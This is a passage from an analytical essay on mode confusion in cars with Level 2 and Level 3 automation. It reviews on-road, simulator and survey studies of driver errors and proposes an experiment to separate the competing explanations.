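| Automation surprise | Perhaps | The car does something she did not expect | A Level 3 car brakes for a lorry that its user has not seen |
| Complacency | Usually | She checks too little because the system has worked well | A Level 2 driver's attention drifts after an hour without a mistake |
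| Deliberate misuse | Yes | She knows her duties and ignores them | A Level 2 driver decides to answer a text message |

Several of these can occur together. If the Air Inter captain was confused about the mode, that would explain the wrong setting, but the crew's failure to check the descent looks more like complacency. The investigators suspected that the crew had almost total confidence in the autopilot.

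Some cases fit the definition awkwardly. A driver who has no idea which mode is active lacks mode awareness, but she holds no false belief, so strictly she is uncertain rather than confused. At 08:20, Ines knew that Level 3 was on but was already wrong about what would follow it. Her mode awareness was incomplete, and her mistake became mode confusion only when the mode changed.

#### Hands on in Level 3, hands off in Level 2

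A driver may keep her hands on the wheel while a Level 3 feature is driving because she thinks the car is in Level 2, which is mode confusion. She may know that it is in Level 3 but believe she has to hold the wheel, which is role confusion. Or she may understand both the mode and her role but not trust the car. Kim and colleagues watched people drive a car with both levels and considered both misunderstanding and distrust. One participant said, "I am trying to figure out the difference between the two different systems", which sounds more like uncertainty than a false belief.

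Even if this driver is confused, resting her hands on the wheel is not a mode error, because it is acceptable in Level 3 as well. She could make a mode error by steering against the system and unintentionally switching it off.

Letting go of the wheel in Level 2 is more serious, at least in a car that requires the driver to hold it. A driver who lets go because she believes Level 3 is on has made a mode error. But Kim and colleagues observed some drivers letting their hands hover beside the wheel, apparently to test what the car could do. They also suggest that drivers may carry a habit over from Level 3 even when they know the mode has changed. That would be a slip, like saying "Come in" when answering the telephone. In a car with hands-free Level 2, letting go is not an error as long as the driver keeps watching the road.

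An observer could tell most of these cases apart by asking the driver which mode the car is in and what she has to do in that mode. But the question may prompt her to look at the display and correct herself.

#### How the definition changes a study's results

Some researchers define mode confusion more broadly. Kim and colleagues start with the strict definition, then deliberately extend the term to cover role confusion and other difficulties. *Towards Context-Aware Modeling of Situation Awareness in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Avetisyan, Yang and Zhou, 2024) also includes uncertainty about roles and responsibilities, but treats complacency as a separate problem.

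Using the term broadly makes practical sense, because a driver who wrongly stops watching the road is in danger whatever the reason. But it makes results hard to compare. Kim and colleagues list 26 observations under mode confusion, of which only three are clearly about which mode was active and the other 23 are about where drivers had their hands.

Plum and Shi (2025), in *Raising Awareness for Confusion*, argue that behaviour alone is a poor measure of what drivers believe. In their example, a driver who answers a text message from her spouse while the car is in Level 2 may think that the car is driving itself, or she may know that it isn't and prioritise the message anyway. A confused driver can also behave correctly, by luck or because the car's display prompts her to.

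A small calculation shows how much this can matter. Let *q* be the share of drivers who are confused, *e* the chance that a confused driver behaves wrongly, and *m* the chance that a driver who knows the mode does so anyway. The share of drivers seen behaving wrongly is then:

*qe* + (1 − *q*)*m*

With the invented values *q* = 10%, *e* = 80% and *m* = 10%, 17% of drivers behave wrongly. A study that counted them all as confused would overstate the true figure of 10% by more than half. It would include the 9% of drivers who knew the mode but behaved wrongly, and miss the 2% who were confused but behaved correctly.

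Plum and Shi know of no standard test of mode awareness for driving, and recommend combining several measures. They also follow Kurpiers and colleagues in distinguishing general knowledge of a car's modes from knowledge of which one is active now, which a driver can lack on the road even after passing a quiz on the manual.

### Comparing the car with the driver's beliefs

Engineers can look for possible mode confusion before anyone drives the car. They describe the car as a state machine, which is a list of modes with rules for how events switch the car between them. They write a second state machine for the mode the driver believes the car is in, feed both the same events, and look for cases where the two modes differ.

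Michael Heymann and Asaf Degani used models of this kind to check whether a display and a user's understanding of a machine are good enough to predict what it will do. Jan Bredereke and Axel Lankenau focused on disagreements that affect safety. John Rushby used a model checker, a program that works through every state a system can reach, because an autopilot has too many combinations to examine by hand. An earlier framework, *Modes in human-automation interaction* (Degani and Kirlik, 1995), also included the environment in which people operate the machine. This matters at Level 3, where traffic often ends a mode.

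#### A worked example

Ines's car has only three modes, so they can be worked through on paper. After a Level 3 takeover, the car always switches to manual. Suppose the same button switches Level 2 on and off, and pressing the brake also switches it off, as in the car Kim and colleagues used.

The driver's version differs only in that she expects a takeover to restore whichever mode was active before Level 3. Her machine therefore needs two versions of Level 3, one that leads back to manual and one that leads back to Level 2. The car's three modes and the driver's four beliefs give 12 possible combinations, but only six can occur when starting from manual driving. The letters in the middle columns show which state follows each event.

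| State | Car's mode | Driver's belief | Level 2 button | Level 3 button | Brake | Takeover | Who controls speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Manual | Manual | B | C | A | – | Driver |
| B | Level 2 | Level 2 | A | D | A | – | Car |
| C | Level 3 | Level 3, then manual | – | – | – | A | Car |
| D | Level 3 | Level 3, then Level 2 | – | – | – | E | Car |
| **E** | **Manual** | **Level 2** | F | D | A | – | **Nobody, once she lifts her foot** |
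| F | Level 2 | Manual | E | C | A | – | Car, though she thinks she does |

Ines's commute follows the route A, B, D, E. In state E, she believes the car is keeping its distance from the vehicle ahead. If that vehicle is 30 metres in front and travelling 20 km/h slower, and neither speed changes, she will hit it in about five and a half seconds, but she may wait for the car to brake. The Dutch road-safety institute SWOV gives a similar example in *What driver-related obstacles are involved in self-driving cars?*, in which a driver brakes too late because he wrongly thinks distance-keeping is on.

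State F is less obvious. If Ines decides in state E to drive by hand, she presses the Level 2 button to switch the feature off. The feature is already off, so pressing the button switches it on. She now thinks she is driving, while the car is steering and controlling its speed.

Pressing the brake in either state makes her belief match the car's state again, so she may never find out that she was wrong and may make the same mistake the next day. A driver who always enters Level 3 from manual driving has even less chance to learn, because her wrong rule gives the right answer every time she follows the route A, C, A.

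Two participants in the study by Kim and colleagues had this expectation and were confused when Level 2 did not return after a takeover. But a survey the researchers cite suggests that drivers generally prefer manual driving after a takeover request. If a manufacturer made the car return to Level 2, drivers who expected manual driving would end up in state F. That is probably the safer mistake, because the car would be controlling its speed and the driver would be watching the road.

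The method shows which mismatches between the car's mode and the driver's beliefs can occur, but not how often they do, and its results depend on a guess about those beliefs. It also misses role confusion unless the engineers write down what the driver thinks she must do in each mode. In state B, for example, the driver correctly believes that Level 2 is on, but she may still think she is allowed to read.

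### Conditions that make confusion likely

Mode confusion is easier when modes feel alike. Ines could not tell Level 2 from Level 3 by the motion of the car.

Mode confusion also arises from transitions the driver did not intend. Some drivers Kim and colleagues observed switched Level 2 off by touching a pedal and did not understand why it had switched off. A driver who does not notice such a change goes straight from state B to state E without having used Level 3. The car could also change mode by itself. When it could no longer detect the lane markings, it stopped steering but kept controlling its speed, which is in effect another mode between Level 2 and manual driving.

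When a control's effect depends on the mode, a person who is mistaken about the mode will take the wrong action when using it. The Level 2 button in state E is one example. The knob in the A320 is another, with more serious results. One click changed the descent angle by 0.1 degrees in one mode and the descent rate by 100 feet per minute in the other. At normal approach speed, the second change is more than three times as large as the first.

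Feedback can be too weak to correct a mistake. The A320 marked each change of autopilot mode with a white box on the pilot's main display for ten seconds. According to the French Ministry of Transport and Tourism report, a pilot could read the name of the mode only by looking within about two degrees of it, and one who expected no change could easily miss the box. A Level 3 user reading e-mail may be looking at another screen. In Ines's car, a tone and a red light announced the takeover, but neither indicated which mode would follow.

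## What studies have found about mode errors in cars with Level 3

Researchers have observed drivers making mode errors in cars with Level 3. In September 2022, Kim and colleagues had 16 people drive a car with manual, Level 2 and Level 3 modes on a city highway in Gothenburg. Drivers also confuse modes in cars without Level 3, so it is harder to determine how much confusion Level 3 adds.

### Sixteen drivers in Gothenburg

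The participants were 44 years old on average, commuted by car every day and regularly used adaptive cruise control. They drove a modified Volvo XC90 and operated Level 2 themselves, while a hidden driver in the back seat simulated Level 3. Another hidden person controlled the display, and a test leader sat beside the participant.

Each drive took about 45 minutes at up to 80 km/h. Level 3 was available for about eight minutes in each direction, in four stretches of one to three minutes, so a participant could hand over control and take it back about eight times. The car was in manual mode after every takeover. Before the drive, the researchers explained that drivers must supervise and hold the wheel in Level 2, but could let go and do something else in Level 3.

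| What drivers did | Times observed | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Let go of the wheel in Level 2 | 11 | 5 |
| Held the wheel in Level 3 | 12 | 3 |
| Were unsure of the mode after a takeover request | 3 | 3 |
| Switched Level 2 off unintentionally | 6 | 3 |
| Tried to switch on Level 3 when it was unavailable | 19 | 4 or 15 |

#### After the takeover

The clearest evidence of mode confusion is that three of the 16 drivers were unsure of the mode after a takeover request. One said, "I was not exactly clear on what kind of mode I was in." The three were 19% of the sample, but with so few people the true share could plausibly be between 4% and 46%.

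All three were confused only at their first takeover request, so one experience may have been enough to teach them the rule. But they could practise it up to seven more times within the hour, while someone who uses a traffic-jam feature twice a month has more time to forget it between uses.

Level 3 also ran for only a few minutes at a time. Kim and colleagues point out that after a longer stretch, drivers might not remember which mode came before Level 3. Drivers who have forgotten that Level 2 was on have no reason to expect the car to return to it, but they may also be less able to predict what the car will do next.

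#### Hands on the wheel

Five drivers let go of the wheel in Level 2, a total of 11 times, but Kim and colleagues cannot say how many of them were confused about the mode. In two of the 11 cases, the driver's hands hovered beside the wheel, which suggests the driver was testing the car. In the other nine, the drivers may have misunderstood the instructions, thought the car was in Level 3, or carried over a habit from Level 3.

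The published counts do not separate cases that occurred before a driver first used Level 3 from those that occurred after. Separating them would have helped, because the earlier cases cannot result from habits carried over from Level 3.

Two of the three drivers who held the wheel in Level 3 did so the whole time. Holding the wheel is harmless, but a misunderstanding that leads drivers to hold it may not be. Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson (2025) analyse the same drives in *Mind Over Matter* and describe two cases in which a driver failed to take over after a takeover request. These drivers moved their hands on the wheel instead of pressing the two buttons that ended Level 3. They assumed they had not been holding the wheel properly, so they mistook the request for the kind of reminder a Level 2 car gives.

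This is probably the most serious error in the study, because the drivers believed they had responded. The test car also contributed to the error. For safety, the researchers had told participants to end Level 3 only with the buttons, not by braking or steering. In a car that hands over control when the driver grips and turns the wheel, the same drivers might have taken over successfully without understanding why.

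Novakazi and colleagues count 25 cases of mode confusion among eight of the 16 drivers. They attribute 24 of these to drivers not understanding what each mode was for, especially that Level 3 relieved them of supervising as well as steering. Under the strict definition, many of these cases would be role confusion. In the remaining case, a driver used to cruise control assumed they could intervene in Level 3 at any time. This caused trouble in the test car, but the assumption would be broadly correct in a real Level 3 car.

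#### Four drivers or fifteen

Kim and colleagues report 19 attempts to switch on Level 3 when it was unavailable, but it is unclear how many drivers made them. The article's text gives four, while its table appears to give 15. Four is more likely because the text describes drivers trying again and again, and four drivers would have averaged nearly five attempts each. If 15 drivers had made the 19 attempts, at most four could have tried more than once.

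The second analysis also favours the lower number. Novakazi and colleagues found 37 errors of commission (wrong or unnecessary actions), including attempts to use Level 3 outside its conditions, but only five drivers made them. The researchers excluded deliberate experiments, so the figure of 15 drivers could still be right, but only if at least ten of them were experimenting.

A driver who presses the Level 3 buttons on a city street may know that she is driving manually and be mistaken only about which modes are available, so these attempts are not mode errors in the strict sense. Novakazi and colleagues trace such mistakes to what drivers had read about automated cars, their experience with cruise control and a general trust in the technology. One participant thought the system would work "anywhere, everywhere", although the researchers had explained the conditions for using it before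 the drive.

#### What the drives leave open

The participants drove for less than an hour, described aloud what they were doing and had three members of the research team in the car. Volvo Cars supported the study and one of the researchers. The two articles describe the same 16 people, so neither independently confirms the other.

The bigger problem is that every participant drove a car with all three modes. Without a comparison group whose car had only Level 2, the study cannot show whether Level 3 caused any of these errors.

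### Mode errors in cars with only Level 2

Banks, Eriksson and colleagues (2018), in *Is partially automated driving a bad idea?*, analysed video of 12 people driving a Tesla Model S on public roads in Warwickshire, England. Each drove for about 40 minutes with a safety driver in the passenger seat. The researchers found five cases of mode confusion among four drivers, who thought Autopilot was on when it was off.

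One driver wanted to find out whether the car would leave the main road by itself. The driver signalled, asked "will it do it?" and let both hands hover by the wheel. A small push on the wheel had already switched Autopilot off, so for a moment nobody was steering. When the car did not leave the main road, the driver took hold of the wheel and told the others not to worry, without realising that Autopilot had already been off. Ines was similarly unaware of her mistake after her takeover.

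Another driver tried to switch Autopilot on with the stalk beside the steering wheel and let go of the wheel, although the display still showed manual mode. The driver then looked at the display, noticed the mistake and quickly took the wheel again.

Wilson, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Driver trust & mode confusion*, observed 21 drivers on a public highway and found the same kind of confusion. As Kim and colleagues describe the results, drivers often noticed a change of mode from the car's speed rather than the display. They realised they were driving manually when the car did not slow down as they expected. Some missed an unintended switch-off even though the car also made a sound. These switch-offs happened early in the drives, which again suggests practice helps.

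Banks and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Endsley of a single Tesla driver, which indicated that such lapses can continue even when the driver has experience with the car and knows the research on automation. Because the study covered only one driver, it cannot show how common this is.

#### Comparing the rates

Banks and colleagues recorded five confusions in about eight hours of driving, or one every 96 minutes. The Gothenburg participants drove for about 12 hours in total and had three confusions after takeover requests. That is one every four hours, a lower rate for the car with Level 3. Drivers also switched Level 2 off unintentionally six times and noticed only after a while. Including those gives one confusion every 80 minutes.

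The comparison therefore depends heavily on what one counts. The drives also differed, because Banks and colleagues took their video from an experiment that prompted drivers to hand over and take back control at certain points. These prompts gave them more chances to get a mode change wrong than they would have had on an ordinary trip.

Drivers can let go of the wheel in Level 2 even when their car doesn't have Level 3. Eleven of the 12 Tesla drivers did so for at least a minute at some point, compared with five of the 16 drivers in Gothenburg. The Tesla drivers had less explicit instructions about their hands, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, it would be a mistake to attribute all the hands-off driving in Gothenburg to Level 3.

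### What happens when Level 3 is added

It is better to compare driving with and without Level 3 in the same study. Feldhütter, Segler and Bengler (2018) come closest to this in *Does Shifting Between Conditionally and Partially Automated Driving Lead to a Loss...*. The car alternated between Level 2 and Level 3 in one stage and offered only Level 2 in another. According to Kim and colleagues' summary, drivers lost mode awareness and made more mode errors when the car alternated between levels than when it had only one automated mode.

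This is the best evidence that adding Level 3 makes mode errors more likely. But adding Level 3 gives the car both a new mode, which feels much like Level 2 but involves different duties, and more ways to change mode. Ines's car can change mode in five ways, but without Level 3 it would have only two. Even if drivers were equally likely to misunderstand any change, they would make more mistakes in the car that changed mode more often.

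Researchers could separate these effects by including a third car that alternates between two Level 2 modes, one that requires hands on the wheel and one that does not. Its drivers would have to track just as many modes, but would have to supervise the car in both automated ones. If they made as few errors as drivers with a single Level 2 mode, the change in duties at Level 3 would be the more likely cause.

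#### Drivers who know the mode and look away anyway

Drivers may also stop watching the road in Level 2 even though they know which mode the car is in. Boos, Feldhütter, Bengler and colleagues (2020) examined this problem in *Mode Errors and Intentional Violations in Visual Monitoring of Level 2 Driving Automation*. They tracked the eyes of 30 people during a 60-minute simulator drive and interviewed them afterwards.

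Participants monitored the system much less during Level 2 driving, and even less the longer it worked reliably. Interviews showed that more than half knew the car was in Level 2 and that they had to monitor it, but neglected to do so. A researcher with only the eye-tracking data could have classed all of them as confused about the mode.

Errors with the controls are easier to interpret than looking away from the road. A driver might knowingly look away because the road is dull, but she gains nothing by lifting her foot and waiting for a speed control that she knows is off. Confusion therefore explains this error much better than deliberate neglect does.

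### What drivers expect before they have tried it

The Gothenburg drivers revealed their expectations only when the car did something they didn't expect. For *Who is performing the driving tasks after interventions?* (2024), Kim, Novakazi and colleagues asked drivers about their expectations directly. They surveyed 838 licensed drivers online between December 2022 and February 2023, most of them living in the United States or Britain.

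Respondents read scenarios in which they were using Level 2 or Level 3 and then pressed the brake, turned the steering wheel or pressed the accelerator. In another Level 3 scenario, the car asked them to take over. Respondents said who would mainly control the speed, the distance to the car ahead and the steering afterwards. The table shows the percentage who expected the driver to do each task, with Level 2 first and Level 3 second.

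| Event | Speed | Distance | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver brakes | 87 / 83 | 85 / 74 | 77 / 52 |
| Driver turns the wheel | 46 / 43 | 47 / 43 | 94 / 85 |
| Driver presses the accelerator | 86 / 82 | 73 / 67 | 44 / 41 |
| Car requests a takeover | – | – | – |
| *Level 3 only* | over 90 | over 90 | over 90 |

Respondents generally expected to take over the task they had interfered with, but disagreed about who would handle the others. They also expected the car to keep more of the driving at Level 3. After braking at Level 3, they split almost evenly over who would steer, and 34% said they would not put their hands on the wheel. If a car's brake pedal switches Level 3 off completely, about half of these people would think the car was steering when nobody was.

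Existing cars make it hard for drivers to form a general rule about what happens when they turn the wheel. The researchers checked the owner's manuals of nine cars from different brands, all with assisted steering and adaptive cruise control. All nine cars kept controlling speed and distance after the driver turned the wheel, but about half of the respondents expected to have to control these themselves. Five of the nine switched off assisted steering when the driver turned the wheel, and the other four left it on.

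#### The conflict with the road study

More than 90% of the respondents expected to do all the driving after a takeover request. In Gothenburg, three of the 16 drivers were confused at that point, and two of them (12.5% of the group) had expected Level 2 to return. These results do not conflict much. If 10% of all drivers expected Level 2 to return, a random group of 16 would include at least two of them almost half the time.

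The questions also differed. The survey asked what would happen after Level 3 without mentioning that Level 2 had been on before, so respondents had no earlier mode to go back to. The wording "The car asks you to take over control" also nearly gives away the answer. The Gothenburg drivers had just been using Level 2, and one said they "still wanted to be in that one" after Level 3. That is a preference as much as a prediction, since a driver could want Level 2 back while knowing that the car might not provide it.

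The survey is therefore good evidence that most people understand a takeover request as a request to drive, but weaker evidence of what they would expect after a trip like Ines's. Researchers could test this by telling half the respondents that Level 2 had been on before the traffic jam.

The respondents also differed over how to take over. They could choose several actions, and 73% said they would put their hands on the wheel, 55% would brake, 46% would turn the wheel and 34% would press a button. The two Gothenburg drivers who put their hands on the wheel in response to the takeover request did what most respondents said they would do, but it did not work in their car.

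Many respondents were guessing about cars they had never used. Only 229 of the 838 had experience with both adaptive cruise control and lane-keeping assistance, and 528 said they had little or no knowledge of driving automation. On average, fewer than 3% answered "I don't know". The researchers take this as a sign of confidence, but people often pick an answer in online surveys even when they are unsure.

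### Simulators, staged drives and surveys

Surveys can reach enough people to show which expectations are common, but they cannot detect a ten-second lapse. They are especially weak at measuring confusion about the mode, because confused drivers do not feel confused until something goes wrong. In *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars*, Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues asked drivers of Level 2 cars whether they always know when the automated mode is on, and the average answer was 4.42 out of 5. The Tesla driver who was not steering would probably have given a high score too.

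In a simulator, researchers can give some people Level 3 and others only Level 2, keep the traffic the same and let a mistake continue until the car leaves its lane. Simulators are therefore the best place to test whether Level 3 causes mode errors. But participants know they cannot get hurt, so they may stop watching the road more readily than they would in a real car. Simulator results are probably more reliable for errors with buttons and pedals, which people do not make on purpose.

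A staged drive on a real road puts people in real traffic, where they have good reason to be careful. It can show how errors begin, for example with an unnoticed push on the wheel, but it shows less about their consequences because a safety driver or a hidden driver is there to prevent a crash. In Gothenburg, the researchers could also learn little about accidental takeovers, such as a knee knocking the wheel, because of the rule against braking or steering in Level 3.

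Studies that use staged drives are also too small to detect uncommon errors. If one driver in 50 makes a particular mistake, there is a 72% chance that none of the 16 drivers in a study will make it. If an error were as rare as the A320 pilots' confusion of descent modes, which happened about once in 100,000 hours, the chance of it occurring in a study with 12 hours of driving would be about one in 8,000.

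None of these studies followed owners of Level 3 cars in everyday use. Plum and Shi point out that buyers can now get Level 2, hands-free Level 2 and Level 3 in the same car, such as a BMW. In such a car, it is even harder to tell from a driver's hands which mode she thinks is on, because she may let go of the wheel in both hands-free Level 2 and Level 3 but may stop supervising only in Level 3.

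Data from owners' cars could help researchers find the rarer errors. A car could record that its driver took over from Level 3, lifted her foot a few seconds later and let the car drift, as Ines did. It could also record that she pressed the Level 2 button twice in quick succession, which might mean she had switched the feature on while trying to switch it off. Researchers would still have to ask her, preferably the same day, which mode she thought the car was in.

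## Whether diffuse responsibility leads to mode confusion

Even if Ines told a researcher that evening which mode she had thought was on, she might not be able to explain why she thought so. One possible cause is that she had lost a firm sense of what was up to her and what was up to the car. The argument for this explanation has four premises:

1. Level 3 ends the driver's duty to supervise.
2. In a car that also has manual driving and Level 2, the duty to watch the road therefore passes back and forth between driver and system within one trip.
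3. Drivers judge their duty by how much control the car seems to have, more than by the mode it displays.
4. A driver who misjudges her duty acts as if another mode were active.

Diffuse responsibility can lead to mode confusion. Much of the reasoning for this conclusion comes from the San Francisco study, in which Novakazi and colleagues assumed from the start that perceived control affects both how responsible drivers feel and how well they know which mode the car is in.

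### Testing the premises

J3016 makes the first premise true by definition, and the second is true of any car with this mix of modes. Ines's duty to watch the road was transferred twice in 21 minutes, and the Gothenburg drivers could hand it over or take it back about 16 times in 45 minutes. But a transfer that both sides follow correctly does not make anyone's sense of duty diffuse, so any diffusion has to come from how drivers judge their duty.

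#### Whether drivers go by the car's apparent control

The San Francisco drivers explained why they did or did not feel responsible. In the Level 2 mode, nine of the 20 said they felt responsible because they were still monitoring or steering, while only two mentioned the icon that meant they had to hold the wheel. This fits the premise well.

Drivers' answers about the Level 4 mode fit this explanation less well. The car had locked the steering wheel and was doing all the driving, and six people gave this as a reason for feeling less responsible. But ten felt responsible because they were in the driver's seat, and four because they could switch the system on or off. Many accepted that the car was in control and felt responsible anyway. In Gothenburg, one driver told Novakazi and colleagues, "I consider myself responsible 100% of the time", and others cited the law.

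The display also seems to have some influence. When Kim and colleagues tested two displays in Gothenburg, drivers let go of the wheel in Level 2 four times with the one that showed a large picture of a hand on the wheel and seven times with the one that used a small icon. These counts are very small, but they are no reason to think that drivers ignore the display. Perceived control is probably one of several cues.

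The direction in which drivers misjudge their duty also matters. *A Hidden Markov Framework to Capture Human–Machine Interaction in Automated Vehicles* borrows two terms from signal detection theory. In a *miss*, the driver fails to act because she wrongly believes the automation is on. In a *false alarm*, she believes she has to act although the automation is handling the task. Diffusion makes people feel too little duty, so it should produce misses. Most of the San Francisco drivers who were wrong felt too much, which should produce false alarms, such as holding the wheel in Level 3. These errors are usually harmless. The diffusion argument therefore applies mainly to the minority who felt too little responsibility at Level 2.

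#### Whether misjudged duty looks like another mode

Novakazi and colleagues traced nearly all their cases of mode confusion to misunderstandings about what each system was for. This supports the fourth premise less strongly than it appears to, because the two categories overlap. The researchers defined such a misunderstanding as a wrong idea of how far the system is meant to help with driving, and their cases of mode confusion included drivers who treated Level 3 as mere assistance. A driver who held the wheel in Level 3 because they thought it only assisted them would count as both, so the link is partly a matter of definition.

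The researchers also assigned each error a single main cause by discussing the videos and interviews until they agreed. This is a reasonable way to explore 16 drives, but it does not test cause and effect statistically.

Two other Gothenburg cases are more relevant to the argument. Drivers repeatedly tried to override the car's steering, and interviews suggested that they were unsure how responsibility was divided. This uncertainty seems to have led directly to these attempts, though in only two cases.

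Many of the drivers studied by Boos and colleagues knew they had to monitor the Level 2 system but neglected to, so inattention alone is poor evidence that a driver has misjudged their duty. These drivers do not refute the fourth premise, which covers only drivers who misjudge their duty.

### Rival explanations

#### The confusion may come first

Ines's mistake suggests the reverse, that mode confusion leads to confusion about responsibility. She wrongly believed that Level 2 was on, so she concluded that the car was controlling its speed and that she didn't have to. If she had known the correct mode, she would have known what to do.

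Novakazi and colleagues also allow that diffuse responsibility may lead to mode confusion, arguing that drivers who understand the modes also understand their responsibility. They counted two of 20 drivers as judging their responsibility correctly in both modes, then used the same 10% as evidence of how few understood the modes. Because they used one figure for both, their data cannot show that either causes the other.

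A weak sense of responsibility can lead to mode confusion by making the driver check the display less often. Suppose a light touch on the brake switches Level 2 off without her noticing, and only the display shows the change. If she looks at the display every ten seconds, she will find out after five seconds on average. If she looks once a minute, it will take 30 seconds on average. At 110 km/h, the car travels about 150 metres in the first case and 900 in the second. She knew the mode at first, but because she felt that the car was handling the driving, she took longer to notice that the mode had changed.

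Diffuse responsibility could plausibly cause mode confusion or result from it, and the two could reinforce each other. The published analyses of the San Francisco and Gothenburg drives do not report how often people looked at the mode display, so they offer no direct evidence that people who feel less responsible check the mode less often.

#### Similar modes may matter more than Level 3

Feldhütter, Segler and Bengler's drivers may have made more errors with Level 3 simply because the car had an extra mode.

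Petermann-Stock makes a more specific version of this objection in the dissertation *Automation und Transition im Kraftfahrzeug*. In two studies, one on a motorway and one in a simulator, drivers used adaptive cruise control and systems that also assisted with or automated steering. The degree of automation affected their mode awareness less than the mental effort of working out which driving tasks were left to them. Drivers made errors of action only when the car offered modes that worked alike, and mostly when switching a system on.

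This finding counts against blaming Level 3 itself for mode confusion. A car with two similar Level 2 modes could be more confusing than one whose Level 3 mode was unmistakable. But Petermann-Stock describes the effort of working out who has which task, so the finding also gives some support to the argument that diffuse responsibility leads to mode confusion. Level 3 also often feels much like Level 2 from the driver's seat, as it did to Ines.

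#### The rule for Level 3 may be clearer than supervision

Drivers already confuse modes in cars with only Level 2, where they must supervise a system that seems to need no help. The Level 3 instruction, that the driver need not watch, is simpler, so the driver of a car with only manual driving and Level 3 might make fewer mistakes than someone using Level 2.

A simulator study gives this objection some support. Forster, Hergeth and colleagues, in *Learning and Development of Mental Models During Interactions with Driving Automation*, had 52 BMW employees switch repeatedly between manual driving, Level 2 and Level 3. The car drove identically in the two automated modes. Before the first round, participants' answers about monitoring already differed clearly between Level 2 and Level 3. Other differences took longer to learn, and participants began to distinguish how lane keeping mattered in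 the two modes only after the fourth round.

However, the researchers had just told participants that they would not have to monitor Level 3 constantly, so the early answers may show only that people remembered the instruction. People can also repeat a rule without feeling released by it. In San Francisco, drivers judged their responsibility correctly far more often at Level 2 than at Level 4, even though the Level 4 rule was simpler. And a clear rule for Level 3 does not help a driver who wrongly thinks Level 3 is on.

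#### The errors may fade with practice

Some Gothenburg drivers kept switching Level 2 off by accident, but uncertainty about the mode after a takeover request arose only at a driver's first request, as Kim and colleagues report. Forster and colleagues' participants also improved over five rounds of six mode changes each. Their ratings of their own learning followed a power law, in which practice helps a lot at first and then less and less. For one of the questions, the fitted curve was:

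rating = 86.58 − 55.36 × *t*<sup>−1.825</sup>

Here *t* is 1 for the questionnaire before the first round, 2 for the one after it, and so on. The curve rises from 31 out of 100 before driving to 71 after one round and 84 after five.

Participants felt they had learned most of what they needed after one round, but their knowledge of the two modes was still improving after the fifth, and some still misunderstood them. The switch from Level 3 down to Level 2 was also slow to become routine. According to the fitted curve, participants looked back and forth between the road, the display and the controls about 32 times on the first attempt and 17 on the second, and did not get down to ten until the fifth. For the switch from manual driving to Level 2, the number dropped from 44 to 12 by the second attempt.

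Practice may therefore clear up confusion about which button does what, at least for frequent users, but it is less likely to correct a mistaken feeling of being off duty. Experience can make that problem worse, since drivers in Boos and colleagues' study monitored Level 2 less the longer it worked reliably. Novakazi and colleagues also cite a seven-month study of people with new Level 1 and Level 2 cars, whose perceptions of the systems continued to shape how they used them.

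#### The argument may prove only role confusion

The hardest objection to answer concerns the gap between action and belief. According to the fourth premise, a driver who misjudges her duty acts *as if* another mode were active, but mode confusion requires her to *believe* that another mode is active. Someone who reads a message in Level 2 because she thinks Level 2 allows reading could still name the mode correctly if asked, so the argument as it stands does not establish its conclusion.

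One reply is to define mode confusion more broadly, as Kim and colleagues do. The argument is then valid but almost trivial, because the definition already counts misjudging one's duty as mode confusion.

A better reply is to add the missing step between misjudging one's duty and holding a false belief about the mode. A driver who feels that little is up to her may stop checking the mode and miss a change. She may also infer from this feeling that Level 3 must be on, because the car seems to need nothing from her. Plum and Shi suggest treating mode awareness as a matter of degree, since a driver can be partly right about a car's modes and partly right about which is active. On that view, role confusion could gradually turn into mode confusion.

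Both routes are plausible, and a strict version of the argument depends on at least one of them. The evidence so far supports the narrower conclusion that unclear responsibility helps to explain role confusion. Unclear responsibility may also cause mode confusion, but the studies have not shown this.

### What Level 3 adds

On any of these views, Level 3 changes what can happen when a driver is wrong about the mode. In a car with only manual driving and Level 2, the driver has to watch the road in every mode. If she mistakes one mode for the other, she may fail to steer or brake, but she will still be looking ahead if she is doing her job. Ines thought she was supervising, so she was watching the road and noticed the car drifting towards the lane marking.

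A Level 3 car has a mode in which the driver may look away, alongside modes in which looking away is dangerous. Suppose Ines thinks her car is in Level 3 when it is in Level 2, and she opens her e-mail. The car keeps steering, so nothing seems wrong. If it then fails to recognise a pallet in the lane, Ines is not watching the road either. Rössger et al. warn of situations like this, in which the driver and the car each proceed as though the other were handling the task. Each mistake about the mode could therefore be more dangerous in a Level 3 car than in a Level 2 car, even if drivers made no more of them.

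Level 3's permission to stop monitoring also makes some inattention safe. Many people stop monitoring Level 2 systems whatever the rules, and someone who would have read her e-mail in a traffic jam anyway is better off with a system designed to allow that. Whether Level 3 increases total harm depends on how much inattention it makes safe and how much it encourages in other modes.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

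Researchers could compare these explanations in a simulator, using four cars that move identically and go through the same number of mode changes per hour. All four allow manual driving, and they differ in what else they offer:

- **Single Level 2:** one hands-on Level 2 mode.
- **Double Level 2:** one hands-on and one hands-free Level 2 mode.
- **Level 3 only:** no Level 2.
- **Mixed:** hands-on Level 2 and Level 3.

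The mixed car would have four versions, to vary drivers' beliefs about the mode separately from their feelings of duty. In one version, a voice names the new mode at every change but does not mention duties. In another, drivers expect a personal report on how well they carried out their duties but get no extra information about the mode. A third version has both the voice and the report, and a fourth has neither. The personal report is based on the experiments on shared monitoring, where expecting individual feedback reduced social loafing.

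Each driver would come back for five sessions, two weeks apart, to simulate occasional use of the feature. At unpredictable moments, the simulator would pause and blank its screens so that the driver couldn't look up the answers to the researchers' questions. She would then say which mode was active and what she had to do in it, and rate from 0 to 100 how responsible she was for noticing a hazard. Between pauses, the researchers would record her eyes, hands and pedal use, and count misses and false alarms separately.

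| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Diffuse responsibility causes mode confusion | In the mixed car, the personal report raises felt duty, and drivers then name the mode correctly more often, even without the voice |
| Confusion comes first | The voice corrects both the mode drivers name and the duty they feel, while the report does not improve their knowledge of the mode |
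| Several similar modes are the problem | The double Level 2 and mixed cars produce equally many errors, and both produce more than the single Level 2 car |
| The Level 3 rule is clearer than supervision | The Level 3-only car produces fewer errors than the single Level 2 car |
| Errors fade with practice | Differences between the cars nearly disappear by the fifth session |
| The problem is only role confusion | Drivers name the right mode but the wrong duty, and the report improves only their answers about duty |

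More than one of these results could appear together, since the explanations do not all exclude one another.

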